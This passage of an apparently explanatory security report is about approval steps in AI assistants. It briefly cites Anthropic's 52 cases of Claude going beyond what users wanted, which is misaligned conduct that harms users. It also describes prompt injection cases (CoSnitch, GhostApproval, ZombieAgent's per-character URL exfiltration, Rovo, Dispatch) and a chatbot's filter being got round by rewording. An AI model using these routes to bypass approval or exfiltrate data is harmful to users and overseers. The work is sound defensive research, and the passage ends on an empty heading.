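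The user interaction metric has only two values, none and required. A link that prefills a prompt needs a click and a keypress, and one that submits the prompt needs only a click, but both count as "required". The score therefore doesn't reflect the skipped approval step, so a tester who wants the vendor to notice it has to describe it in words.

Scores for similar flaws also depend heavily on the rater's judgement. Microsoft described another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-26136, with the same sentence it used for CoSnitch. The March record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) gives this flaw only 6.5, because Microsoft counted harm to confidentiality alone. The copy in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) gives it 7.5, and the whole difference arises because this copy rates the attack as needing no user interaction. Microsoft may have revised its rating between the two copies, or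 one of them may be wrong.

Scope is harder to judge for an assistant with connectors. Radical Notion, a website that explains the metrics, describes a scope change as harm that crosses a security or trust boundary. A Copilot flaw that exposes a Gmail account arguably does so, since Google controls access to the mailbox, but the user had given Copilot that access. Microsoft did choose "changed" for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) lists that flaw at 9.3, although Microsoft rated its effect on availability as none. If Microsoft had also chosen "changed" for CoSnitch and kept its other ratings, the score would have been 9.6.

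The base score assumes a reasonable worst case, so it doesn't measure how serious the flaw is for a particular user. CVSS's environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the ratings to its own circumstances. The advisory's data file lists an environmental score of 0.0, but this is a placeholder, since the vector contains no environmental metrics.

For an employee who has no connectors and has never told Copilot anything sensitive, an assessor might reduce confidentiality and integrity to "low" (0.22 each) and availability to "none". The impact is then 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78) = 2.51, and the score falls to 5.4, or "Medium".

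Her colleague in finance has connected a mailbox full of payment details and password-reset links. The assessor keeps confidentiality and integrity at "high", sets availability to "none", and marks confidentiality as especially important, which multiplies its weight by 1.5. The score goes back up to 8.8. If the colleague then connects her files and calendar, an attacker can take much more, but the score stays at 8.8 because the formula caps the impact. The tester should therefore list each connected account and the data a prompt could reach in it.

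*Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), stresses that CVSS measures severity and shouldn't be the only tool for assessing risk. Other official ratings can change quickly. OpenCVE's history shows that the technical impact of CoSnitch changed from "partial" to "total" on 27 August and back to "partial" the next day, without an explanation.

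### What to put in the report

A vendor has to reproduce the flaw before it can fix it. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* ask for the type of issue, the product and version or web address, any special configuration, steps that work on a fresh install, a proof of concept and the impact. For an option that skips approval, a useful report would contain:

- the table of results from the controlled test, with times, accounts and browser states
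- what the product should have done (waited) and what it did (submitted the prompt)
- the identifier of each conversation, which Microsoft specifically requests for Copilot
- which connectors were on, and what dummy data the prompt reached
- any further harm that the tester considers likely but didn't test
- how she found the option, with the assistant's own statements marked as unverified

The full link belongs only in the vendor's reporting portal. If she publishes later, she can explain the cause and the consequence without including a link that readers could reuse.

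Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* shows that its security response centre valued older reports that had a proof of concept with nothing superfluous in it and analysed the root cause as far as the researcher could determine it. For reports from 20 October 2026 onward, Microsoft replaced its three quality levels with a single standard for a "complete" report. For a critical information disclosure flaw in Copilot, a complete report can earn $12,000 and an incomplete one $1,200.

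Microsoft also expects researchers to verify their findings, including any that an AI tool helped produce. It may suspend people who send large numbers of reports that no human has checked. A tester who submitted every parameter name an assistant repeated could easily be one of them.

### What bounty programmes cover

Microsoft's Copilot programme covers the consumer assistant on the web, in Edge, in its Windows and mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. System prompt leaks and prompt injection that affects only the attacker don't normally earn an award, so Copilot's disclosure of the autorun parameter probably wouldn't have qualified on its own. The flaw that qualified was a link that acted in another person's account.

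Microsoft 365 Copilot has its own programme, which Microsoft tied to Zero Day Quest, a hacking event for invited researchers. Others may still be eligible because Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) announced in December 2025 that its online services would be in scope by default. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft broadens bug bounty scope to include any vulnerability affecting its services* (2025) explains that this applies from the day each service launches. The standard award for a complete report of a critical flaw is $5,000. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* cites the wider scope as one reason Microsoft's yearly bounties rose from $17 million, shared by 344 researchers, to more than $20 million, shared by 562.

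To receive a bounty from Microsoft, researchers must keep a flaw confidential until it is fixed, then withhold details that would help attackers for another 30 days. Microsoft says the 30 days give people time to update. That reason hardly applies when Microsoft fixes the flaw on its own servers, since customers have nothing to install.

Researchers who set a deadline for the fix lose their claim to a bounty. This gives them a reason to stay quiet even when a vendor is slow to fix the flaw, and the CoSnitch fix took eight months. Confidentiality keeps attackers from learning of the flaw through the report, but it also keeps users from learning about a link that may already be in use. A researcher who thinks it is more dangerous to leave users unwarned may have to forgo the bounty.

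### Safe harbour

Testing someone else's service can break computer-misuse laws even when the tester means well. A safe harbour is an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and won't take legal action over it. Microsoft treats research that follows its terms as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also promises not to pursue accidental or good-faith violations, but it alone decides which qualify.

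Connectors can take a test outside this protection, because Microsoft can't give permission on behalf of another company. A tester who connects a Gmail account to Copilot is also using Google's service, and one who sends test data to an outside logging site is also using that site's service. She can reduce the risk by keeping her dummy data in OneDrive, which belongs to Microsoft, and by checking another company's rules before using its service.

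HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for many companies, offers its customers two standard safe harbor statements. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes one for research on websites, software and other traditional systems, and another for AI research, such as testing a model's unintended outputs or trying to get past its safeguards. HackerOne (2026) introduced the AI statement on 20 January. A company can adopt either statement without the other. Finding a hidden link parameter looks like traditional research, while questioning the assistant about it looks more like AI research, so a tester who plans to do both should check whether the company has adopted both statements. Neither statement adds a product to a programme's scope.

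HackerOne also differs from Microsoft in arguing that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith. It adds that a company shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. This position is better for researchers, who otherwise depend on the judgement of the company whose flaw they reported. Under Microsoft's terms, researchers are safest if they ask before doing anything doubtful, and Microsoft gives considerable weight to such requests.

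CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice also said in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges under the same act over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it doesn't apply in other countries.

### Checking a fix on someone else's server

Outsiders can compare the old and new versions of an installed program after a vendor fixes it. But if the vendor makes the fix on its own servers, the old version disappears and nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. The tester therefore has to save her evidence, including scripts, screen recordings and results, before she sends the report.

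After the vendor announces a fix, she should run all 60 loads again, as loacker did in a simpler form when checking that Atlassian's links no longer ran their text. The loads with text alone show whether the page still prefills the box. If it does, and the candidate no longer submits the text, the fix has worked for those accounts. An empty box is much weaker evidence, because the vendor may have broken prefilling and left the option in place.

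She can't tell from a clean result alone whether the vendor deleted the option, blocked links from other sites or filtered the particular prompt she reported. She can test some of these possibilities by changing the prompt and the way she opens the link. She should also try the vendor's other products and any similar parameters she found in the saved scripts. Microsoft may pay separately for the same flaw in several places if each needs its own fix.

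A later release can bring the option back without changing the version number that users see. By then the tester may be working on something else, and her permission to test may have expired. The vendor should therefore add the four links to the automated tests it runs before each release, and stop the release if any of them submits a prompt without a keypress.

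## Designing an approval step that outside input cannot switch off

Removing a parameter such as autorun closes one route around user approval. To close the routes nobody has found yet, a vendor has to build the approval step so that no request can bypass it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the best advice on how to do that. It lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, two of which, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults, determine most of what an approval step has to do.

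Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They are also skeptical of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. An assistant should therefore apply the same check to a typed prompt, a link, a scheduled job and a request retried after an error. Copilot's page waited for a keypress when a link contained only text, but adding one more parameter to the link removed that wait.

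*Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) restates the principle as checking each requested action for authenticity, integrity and authorisation. For Maria's assistant, that means checking that the request came from her, that the action about to run is the one she saw, and that she agreed to it.

With fail-safe defaults, the assistant asks for approval in any situation its designers forgot. To achieve this, the designers list the situations in which it may act without asking, and it asks in all others. If they listed the situations in which it must ask instead, it would act without asking in any they left out. The assistant should therefore ask when a tool has no rule, a prompt has no recorded source or a setting has a misspelled value.

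This default also makes mistakes easier to find. Users complain quickly when a product asks for approval too often, but a mistake that lets actions skip approval can go unnoticed in normal use. For example, nobody who used Copilot in the ordinary way would have come across autorun.

### What the check has to record

The approval check must run outside both the model and the web page, because an attacker's text can influence the model and an attacker's link can change what the page does. That means running it on the server for a web assistant, and in the program that carries out the tool calls for an installed coding assistant.

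Submission approval is harder to move to the server, since the server can't observe a keypress. But the server does receive the address the browser requested, including every parameter after the question mark, so it can record that a conversation began with a link containing a prompt, whatever the page reports later. Browsers don't send the part of an address that follows a # sign, so a product that relies on this record shouldn't accept prompts there.

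The server should also label all other text that enters the model's input as typed text, a web page, an email, a file or a saved memory. Ordinary code attaches a label when the text arrives, and the model can't change the label. A memory the assistant saved while reading a web page keeps the label "web page". Otherwise an instruction like the one Varonis planted in Copilot's memory would return weeks later looking like the user's own words.

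The product has to tie each consent to one exact action with its arguments resolved, meaning that each name is replaced with what it refers to, such as a contact's name with an email address or a shortcut with the real file. The product then computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the tool or any argument changes, and stores it with the user's answer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) has a similar rule for servers that pass requests on to another service. If these servers track consent in browser cookies, they must sign the cookies or keep the record on the server, and they must tie each consent to a particular client program rather than record only that the user has consented.

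Matching consent loosely can let dangerous actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous actions that its automatic reviewer allowed. In most of them, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user said earlier authorised the action. For example, one user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, which didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. A fingerprint comparison can't make this mistake, but it treats two differently worded commands with the same effect as different actions, so the user has to answer twice.

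An approval should expire after a few minutes and work only once. If Maria approves an email, the assistant shouldn't be able to send it again an hour later, when she has forgotten approving it and the conversation contains new text from outside sources.

Finally, the approval rules need to be stored where links, web pages, project files and the assistant's own tools can't change or override them. The VS Code flaw arose because Copilot could edit the file containing its own approval setting. A user's own rules can also be too broad. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any rule that allows every Python command, because such a rule would let commands that can do almost anything run without reaching the reviewer. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

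### The check, and a link that tries to pass it

The following pseudocode puts these requirements together. The first function runs in the page and the other two on the server.

```
submit(text, keypress):
    if there was no keypress:
        put text in the input box and stop
    send text to the server

receive(text, label):
    if the page's address carried text:  label = "link"
    if label is missing:                 label = "unknown"
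    add label to session.sources
    pass text to the model

check(action):                           # before every tool call
    a = resolve(action)                  # real file, full address, all arguments
    if a is incomplete:                  REFUSE
    rule = policy[a.tool]                # the assistant cannot edit policy
    if rule is NEVER:                    REFUSE
    if rule is ALLOW and session.sources is only "typed":
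        RUN a
    else:
        show a and session.sources to the user, and wait
        if she approves fingerprint(a), unexpired and unused:
            mark the approval as used
            RUN a
        else:                            REFUSE
```

When a tool returns text, the server also adds the source of that text to the session. A missing or misspelled rule is neither NEVER nor ALLOW, so the server asks the user. If the server can't resolve an action, it refuses the action without asking, because it would have nothing accurate to show the user.

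Suppose an attacker sends Maria a link like the one in CoSnitch. Normally, `submit` puts the text in the box, and the attack stops there unless she sends it. Now suppose a developer has left an automatic submission option in the page. The page sends the text without a keypress, but the server labels the text "link" because it received the address.

The model then requests a search of her mail. The rule for searches is ALLOW, but she didn't type the text, so the server requires her to confirm that a link she opened may search her mail. If she closes the tab without answering, the search never runs. In CoSnitch, by contrast, the prompt ran to completion after the victim closed the tab.

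If Maria agrees, the assistant reads the messages and the model generates a request to fetch an address that contains the stolen data. This request's fingerprint differs from that of the search she approved, so the server prompts her again and shows the complete address, including the name of the attacker's server. The theft succeeds only if she mistakenly approves both requests.

The check covers only tool calls. In SearchLeak, the data left when the browser requested an image, which isn't a tool call in this design. Complete mediation requires the vendor to either treat such requests as actions or block them. The check also can't stop an attacker's prompt from making the assistant give Maria a false answer.

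It also adds interruptions in ordinary use. When Maria types her request about the plumber's invoice, the first mail search runs without approval. Reading the invoice adds "email" to the session's sources, so the assistant then asks before it creates the calendar entry, as it should, but also before any further search, which she may find tedious. A product could reasonably ask only before an action that sends data out, changes something or can't be undone, and let searches continue, because an attacker gains little from a search if he can't get the results.

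### GhostApproval

The check also depends on showing the user the right action. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported that six coding assistants failed to do this. Wiz's *GhostApproval* used symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file elsewhere, so a program that writes to the link changes that file. In Wiz's test, a project contained a link that looked like a settings file but pointed to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can log in to the developer's computer. The project included instructions for the assistant to update the "settings". If the developer asked the assistant to set up the project, the assistant could add the attacker's key to that list.

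Claude Code, Cursor and Google Antigravity asked for approval but showed only the harmless name, while Augment didn't ask at all. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote to the file first and offered to undo the change afterwards, when the attacker's key already worked.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
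| Claude Code | A question with the harmless name | Rejected the report, though current versions warn the user |
| Cursor | The proposed change under the harmless name | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the harmless name | Fixed, with a CVE number under consideration |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report, then gave no update |
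| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report and promised an update, which had not arrived |

In several of the products, the model had detected the problem. Claude's written reasoning identified the file as a link to Claude's own settings, while the dialog described the change as an edit to "project_settings.json". The code that drew the dialog used the name in the request and never looked up the real file. Having the model write the warning would be a poor fix, because text in the project could cause it to leave the warning out. The dialog code should look up the real file itself, and the product should then write to the file it displayed instead of following the link again, in case someone has changed the link in between.

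Wiz recommends resolving links before showing the dialog, warning when the real file is outside the project, and never writing before the user agrees. The check above does all of this except the warning, which would need one more line.

Anthropic argued that the flaw was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it aims to prevent. The user had confirmed that she trusted the folder when she started Claude Code and had then approved the edit, so in Anthropic's view the product had respected both decisions and the mistake was hers. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information, and that a user can't make a meaningful decision if she sees one file name while the product writes to another file. Wiz didn't claim to have the final answer, but noted that Amazon, Google and Cursor had all treated the problem as a vulnerability.

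Wiz has the better argument. Trust in a folder doesn't extend to a file outside it, and the user's second decision was about a different file, so neither decision covered the write that took place. TrustFall's default-yes dialogs show that the user may have trusted the folder with a single careless keypress. Anthropic has a point that a better dialog offers limited protection, because a developer who trusts a malicious project may then run its installation script, which can do the same damage without a symbolic link.

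The two companies' accounts of the fix are hard to reconcile. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had added a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 for Claude Code. If Wiz tested that version, the warning must have failed to appear in this case. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards look up the real file and, if it is sensitive, warn the user before writing to it.

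### How often people say yes

An accurate dialog helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic's post on building auto mode reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to each one.

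A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve commands without reading them carefully, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users may read plans more carefully than commands, but plans may also be wrong more often.

In a controlled study described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

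These figures come from a company that was making automatic review its default. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. The study also hid each dangerous command among similar requests, so its results may not apply when someone clicks a link and unexpectedly has to decide whether it may read her mail. Even so, the result is bad enough that no vendor should rely on users to catch a dangerous command in a long series of routine ones.

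Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn approval off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had run Claude Code in the mode that skips permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. Among active users of the terminal version, 5% had written a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad.

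A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts. The operating system confines commands to certain files and network addresses, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about commands that stay within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

Going by the study, that reduction would keep the developer in the early part of a session, when testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands, compared with 5% later. She would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands. Sandboxing therefore improves safety more by limiting what an approved command can reach than by making users more attentive.

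### Asking always, asking by risk, and automatic review

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before every file change and shell command. Asking every time is the simplest rule to build and test, and it suits products that rarely act, such as an assistant that sends a few emails a week. A coding assistant may run hundreds of commands a day, and the figures above show how users respond to that many approval requests.

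A product with risk-based approval asks the user only before actions that could do serious harm. Risk depends mainly on whether the user can undo the action and who else it affects. Reading a project file needs no approval, but deleting rows from a live database does. The same action can also be safe in one place and harmful in another, as when code is sent to a public repository instead of the company's private one. The designers have to classify each action in advance, and by the principle of fail-safe defaults, the product should treat any unclassified action as risky.

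Auto mode adds a third method, in which a separate model reviews actions on the user's behalf. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported its launch in March 2026, and in August Anthropic made it the default on several plans. Claude Code still sorts actions by risk first, allowing file reads and edits inside the project without review and sending most other actions, such as shell commands and web fetches, to the separate model.

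The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the content of files and web pages. Claude therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page never reaches it. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action, or stops if it is running unattended.

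The classifier blocked 937 of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943. A person who clicks through routine prompts adds almost nothing to automatic review, though this doesn't apply to someone who carefully examines a few important actions.

The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. A faster first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the real mistakes but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would bring back the interruptions auto mode was meant to remove.

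Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

Two outside companies tested the classifier for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without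 it.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding assistant Codex, are more informative about automatic review in general. With full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without review (137 of 720), compared with 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer (42 of 720). Review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, but the remaining rate would still be unacceptable for a mailbox. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, which may perform differently.

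Automatic review relies on a classifier that uses the user's messages to decide what she has authorised. If a product sends the text of a prompt-carrying link as a user message without her approval, the classifier will treat the attacker's instructions as hers. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in Claude Code. When Claude gives part of a task to a second agent, its instructions reach that agent as a user message and look fully authorised, so the classifier also checks them before Claude hands them over. Links need a similar safeguard, either a page that always waits for a keypress or the source labels on the server.

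For most products, combining these methods works best. Fixed rules should block a few actions outright and always require user approval for others, such as sending private data to a new recipient. A classifier can review the large middle group of actions, where asking the user would achieve little. It may block an action or add an approval request, but it shouldn't be able to remove a request that a fixed rule requires. As Anthropic acknowledges, any defence based on probabilities will miss some attacks.

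### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an assistant can comply with its specification without ever asking the user for approval. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations. It only recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls, that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and that they show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server.

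The requirements on that page mostly concern servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients call their tools and clean up outputs. Clients, however, must treat a tool's annotations, which describe how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise a malicious server could describe a destructive tool as harmless and so stop the client from asking the user for approval.

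A July 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is not a formal requirement, because it is in lower case and the same page says that only the capitalised words carry their formal meaning. The page also says that the protocol can't enforce principles like this one. An assessor should therefore test a product's approval step even if the vendor says it follows MCP.

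The rules are firmer for installing tools. Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server* covers products that let users install a server on their computer with one click. Before running anything, the product must show a warning and the exact command in full, including all arguments. This is close to the rule that GhostApproval calls for, but it applies only to installation.

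The July revision also lets a server pause during a tool call to request more information from the user. The server writes that question, so the product shouldn't treat the user's answer as approval for an action. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that the client resumes by sending the original call again with the answers attached, and that MCP doesn't itself ensure that the action happens only once. A payment could therefore go through twice on one approval. To prevent this, the product should give each approved action its own identifier, and the software that carries out the action should refuse to carry out an action with the same identifier twice.

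### Keeping a removed option from returning

A removed option may come back if a developer restores an old file or copies code from another product. Ordinary use won't reveal it, so the vendor has to check for it specifically in its regression tests, which run automatically before each release to check that old faults haven't returned.

A test for the old parameter's name is necessary but not sufficient, just as a test of q alone would have missed autorun. A better set of tests checks the rule itself by several routes:

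- Run the four links from the controlled test in every product that accepts links.
- List every parameter that the code reads from an address, compare the list with an approved one, and hold the release if a new name appears. This catches an option that has returned under another name.
- Search the code for every place that can send text to the model or run a tool, and fail if any of them bypasses the check.
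- Call a tool that has no rule, send a prompt with no source label, and enter a misspelled setting. The product should ask each time.
- Approve an action, then change one character in its arguments. The product should ask again, as it should when an approval has expired or has already served once.
- Place a symbolic link in a project and ask for an edit. The dialog should show the real file, which should stay unchanged until the user answers.
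- Tell the assistant to change its own approval settings, both directly and through text in a file. Both attempts should fail.

The vendor should also check that the tests fail when the old option is present. An engineer can put the option back in a private copy of the product and run the tests there. If they still pass, they are probably testing the wrong page, or a login screen is stopping the link before it reaches the assistant.

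The tests should run on the version that customers receive, because a development version may have different options switched on. For a web assistant, they should also run every night on the live service, because vendors can change a server setting without releasing new code. If only some accounts have a new feature, the nightly run needs a test account that has it.

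## Limiting what an assistant can do when approval fails

Release tests can detect a broken approval step, but not a user approving the wrong action. A vendor therefore also has to limit what an attacker's prompt can do when approval fails. Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, means giving a component only the access its present task needs. In an assistant, that covers the accounts it can use, the tools it can call and the places it can send data.

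### Reducing Maria's grants

Maria's assistant needs her mail and calendar to handle her request about the plumber's invoice. She may also have connected a file store and her team's chat months ago, for work she has since finished. Neither helps with the invoice, but a malicious prompt could make the assistant search both. If she disconnects them, reconnecting one later takes a minute on the consent screen. Varonis gives Rovo's customers similar advice, and suggests giving the assistant no access to legal, HR, finance and incident-response material.

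An OAuth grant consists of named permissions called scopes. Gmail, for example, has separate scopes for seeing message headers, reading whole messages and sending mail. The assistant's maker chooses which scopes to request, and Maria often has to accept the whole list or do without the connector. Her task requires reading mail but not sending it. A scope for reading mail normally covers the entire mailbox, so if the assistant should see only the plumber's messages, the vendor has to enforce that limit in its own software.

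Reading and writing should be separate permissions, because a write can send data to outsiders as well as change something. If the assistant adds an outside guest to a calendar entry, the calendar service may email the details to that guest. Sharing a document with an outside address can also expose its contents. The only write permission Maria needs is to create calendar entries without guests.

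The grant also lasts much longer than the task. An OAuth access token often expires after about an hour, but the assistant usually also holds a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens until somebody revokes the grant. If Maria uses her mailbox through the assistant for ten minutes a week, the grant is idle 99.9% of the time, and a malicious link could use it at any moment. A product could keep the connector locked until she unlocks it for a task. She has to unlock it herself, outside the model's control, because otherwise the attacker's prompt could unlock it by starting a mail task.

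Giving an assistant access for one task is safer than giving it access for a whole session, though session access would be easier to build in many products. Suppose Maria asks about an invoice in her mail in the morning and about an unfamiliar web page in the afternoon. If access lasts the whole session, instructions hidden in the page could make the assistant search her mail. Access limited to the task would have ended once the assistant answered the invoice question. It is hard to tell when a task has ended, because people drift from one request to the next. A product could treat each message as a new task and keep only the connectors that message needs, though it will sometimes guess wrong and Maria will have to reopen one.

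### What a signed-in account proves

The server can use a valid session to identify which account a request came from and a grant to check what that account may access, but neither shows that Maria asked for the action.

Dispatch, a Claude feature that lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, relied too heavily on the user's signed-in session. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, published by the security company Forever Security, November 2026) reports that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary session on the claude.ai website. A browser extension that could run scripts on that site could therefore send Claude Desktop instructions as if it were the user.

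The extension in Weizman's test stayed within its browser permissions, while Claude Desktop installed a software package that opened the Calculator program, a harmless stand-in for malware. Claude asked for approval first, but the requests appeared in the web page that the extension controlled, so the extension could answer them.

ThisBash requires a malicious or compromised browser extension. Such an extension can already read pages and act in accounts where the user is signed in, and ThisBash extends its reach to the operating system. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the researchers tested the attack on one computer. They also described, but did not demonstrate, an attack that starts in a home browser and reaches a work laptop using the same Claude account. They reported no real attacks.

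The researchers say Anthropic accepted their report as valid in May, closed it as a duplicate of a known issue, and told them in October that it would retire Dispatch by the end of that month. On 6 November, The Hacker News reported that some existing users could still use Dispatch, according to the help page, and the researchers said the flaw could still be exploited. Weizman believes two other Claude features allow the same attack, but he has not published a test of them.

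The program with more power should itself check whether the user has approved a command. If Claude Desktop showed the request in its own window, a browser extension could not click the approval button. This would be inconvenient for someone working from a phone, so the phone app is a reasonable second place to ask. A vendor could also require the user to pair each device with the desktop program, and give remote tasks fewer tools than local ones. Meanwhile, anyone who doesn't need to control Claude from another device can turn off cross-device Dispatch, as the researchers recommend.

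### Narrow tools and checked arguments

A tool that runs any shell command can do almost anything the user can, whereas one that creates a calendar entry from a title and a date can do very little. If the calendar tool has no field for guests, it doesn't need a rule against inviting strangers.

Anthropic narrowed an interface in this way in Claude for Chrome, its browser extension. Before May 2026, the claude.ai page could pass the extension any text as a prompt. The page can now select only from nine fixed tasks, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026), so an attacker who controls the page can no longer write the prompt. But three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar, and the security company Manifold Security found that another extension could still start them without the user's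 involvement.

By default, Claude for Chrome asks for approval before such a task reads anything. If the user has turned on the mode that acts without asking, the task runs. Manifold also found an internal setting that starts the extension with its permission checks off. Outsiders could not change this setting directly, but another bug that let them do so would remove the remaining approval step. Anthropic had released no patch for either problem by 14 July 2026.

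Even a narrow tool takes arguments, and the server has to check that the user is allowed to use each value. *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, by the security company Praetorian, describes a company chatbot whose requests included an account number. The server didn't check that the number belonged to the signed-in user. Praetorian tried the numbers from 1 to 57, five times each, and obtained summaries of other users' conversations, some of which included the users' names.

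The chatbot had standing instructions to protect sensitive information and a filter for malicious prompts. It declined direct requests for a conversation history but answered a reworded one. The repair belonged in the server rather than in a better filter, because the server should never have given the model another person's conversations. The server should take the account from the signed-in session and ignore any account number in the request. Each time the model selects a file or message, the server should check whether the user may open it.

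A tester can check for this flaw by planting an invented phrase in one of her own accounts and trying to retrieve it from another. Retrieving the phrase is stronger evidence than getting a summary, since a model may invent a plausible history when asked for one. The test also exposes nobody's real conversations.

### Addresses that the model writes

In a web-fetch tool, the address is the argument that needs the most care, because any data written into it reaches whoever runs the site. The AI security company PromptArmor describes this problem in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026. PromptArmor gave Rovo a document with hidden instructions and asked it to organise some Jira tickets. Without asking for approval, Rovo sent tickets and Confluence pages to an outside server by opening an address that contained them.

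Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor found that the attack still worked with search off. The setting removed Rovo's search function but left the tool that opens search results. An administrator who had used the setting could reasonably have believed that Rovo no longer had web access.

PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", although the user has to upload the document and make a request. It reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number, but heard nothing more despite sending two further messages. Atlassian's July fix to the Rovo link closed a different route, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that it also closed this one. No fix had been confirmed as of 8 August, and no public confirmation is known since then. Nobody else has publicly reproduced PromptArmor's finding about the web-search setting.

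Until Atlassian confirms a fix, customers can restrict who uses Rovo and what it can reach. Administrators can block it for particular apps, and Enterprise customers can also choose which user groups have access. But The Hacker News notes that blocking Rovo in one Jira app leaves its chat and search available if Rovo is still on in another Jira app on the same site. After changing any of these settings, an administrator should test the change by asking the assistant to open a page on a server she controls, then checking that server's log for the request.

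A vendor can limit which addresses the fetch tool accepts. One possible rule lets the model open any address it has read but not build or alter one, so it can't append private data. The ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT shows how to get around such a rule. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the attacker supplied ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data.

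If an assistant leaks a password by fetching one address per character, a 16-character password takes 16 requests. A limit of five fetches per task would reduce the loss to five characters, but it would also prevent research that needs more pages. Accepting only addresses that the user typed or a search returned is safer, but the assistant then can't follow a link in an email. A short list of approved sites is stricter, but SearchLeak showed that an approved site may pass data on.

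ZombieAgent could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, as CoSnitch did in Copilot's. Permission to read a page should not include permission to save anything from it. Before saving a note to memory, the assistant should show the user the exact note and its source, and save it only if she agrees. To avoid asking constantly, it could save notes automatically in conversations that contain only text she typed.

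### Ten routes out of one account

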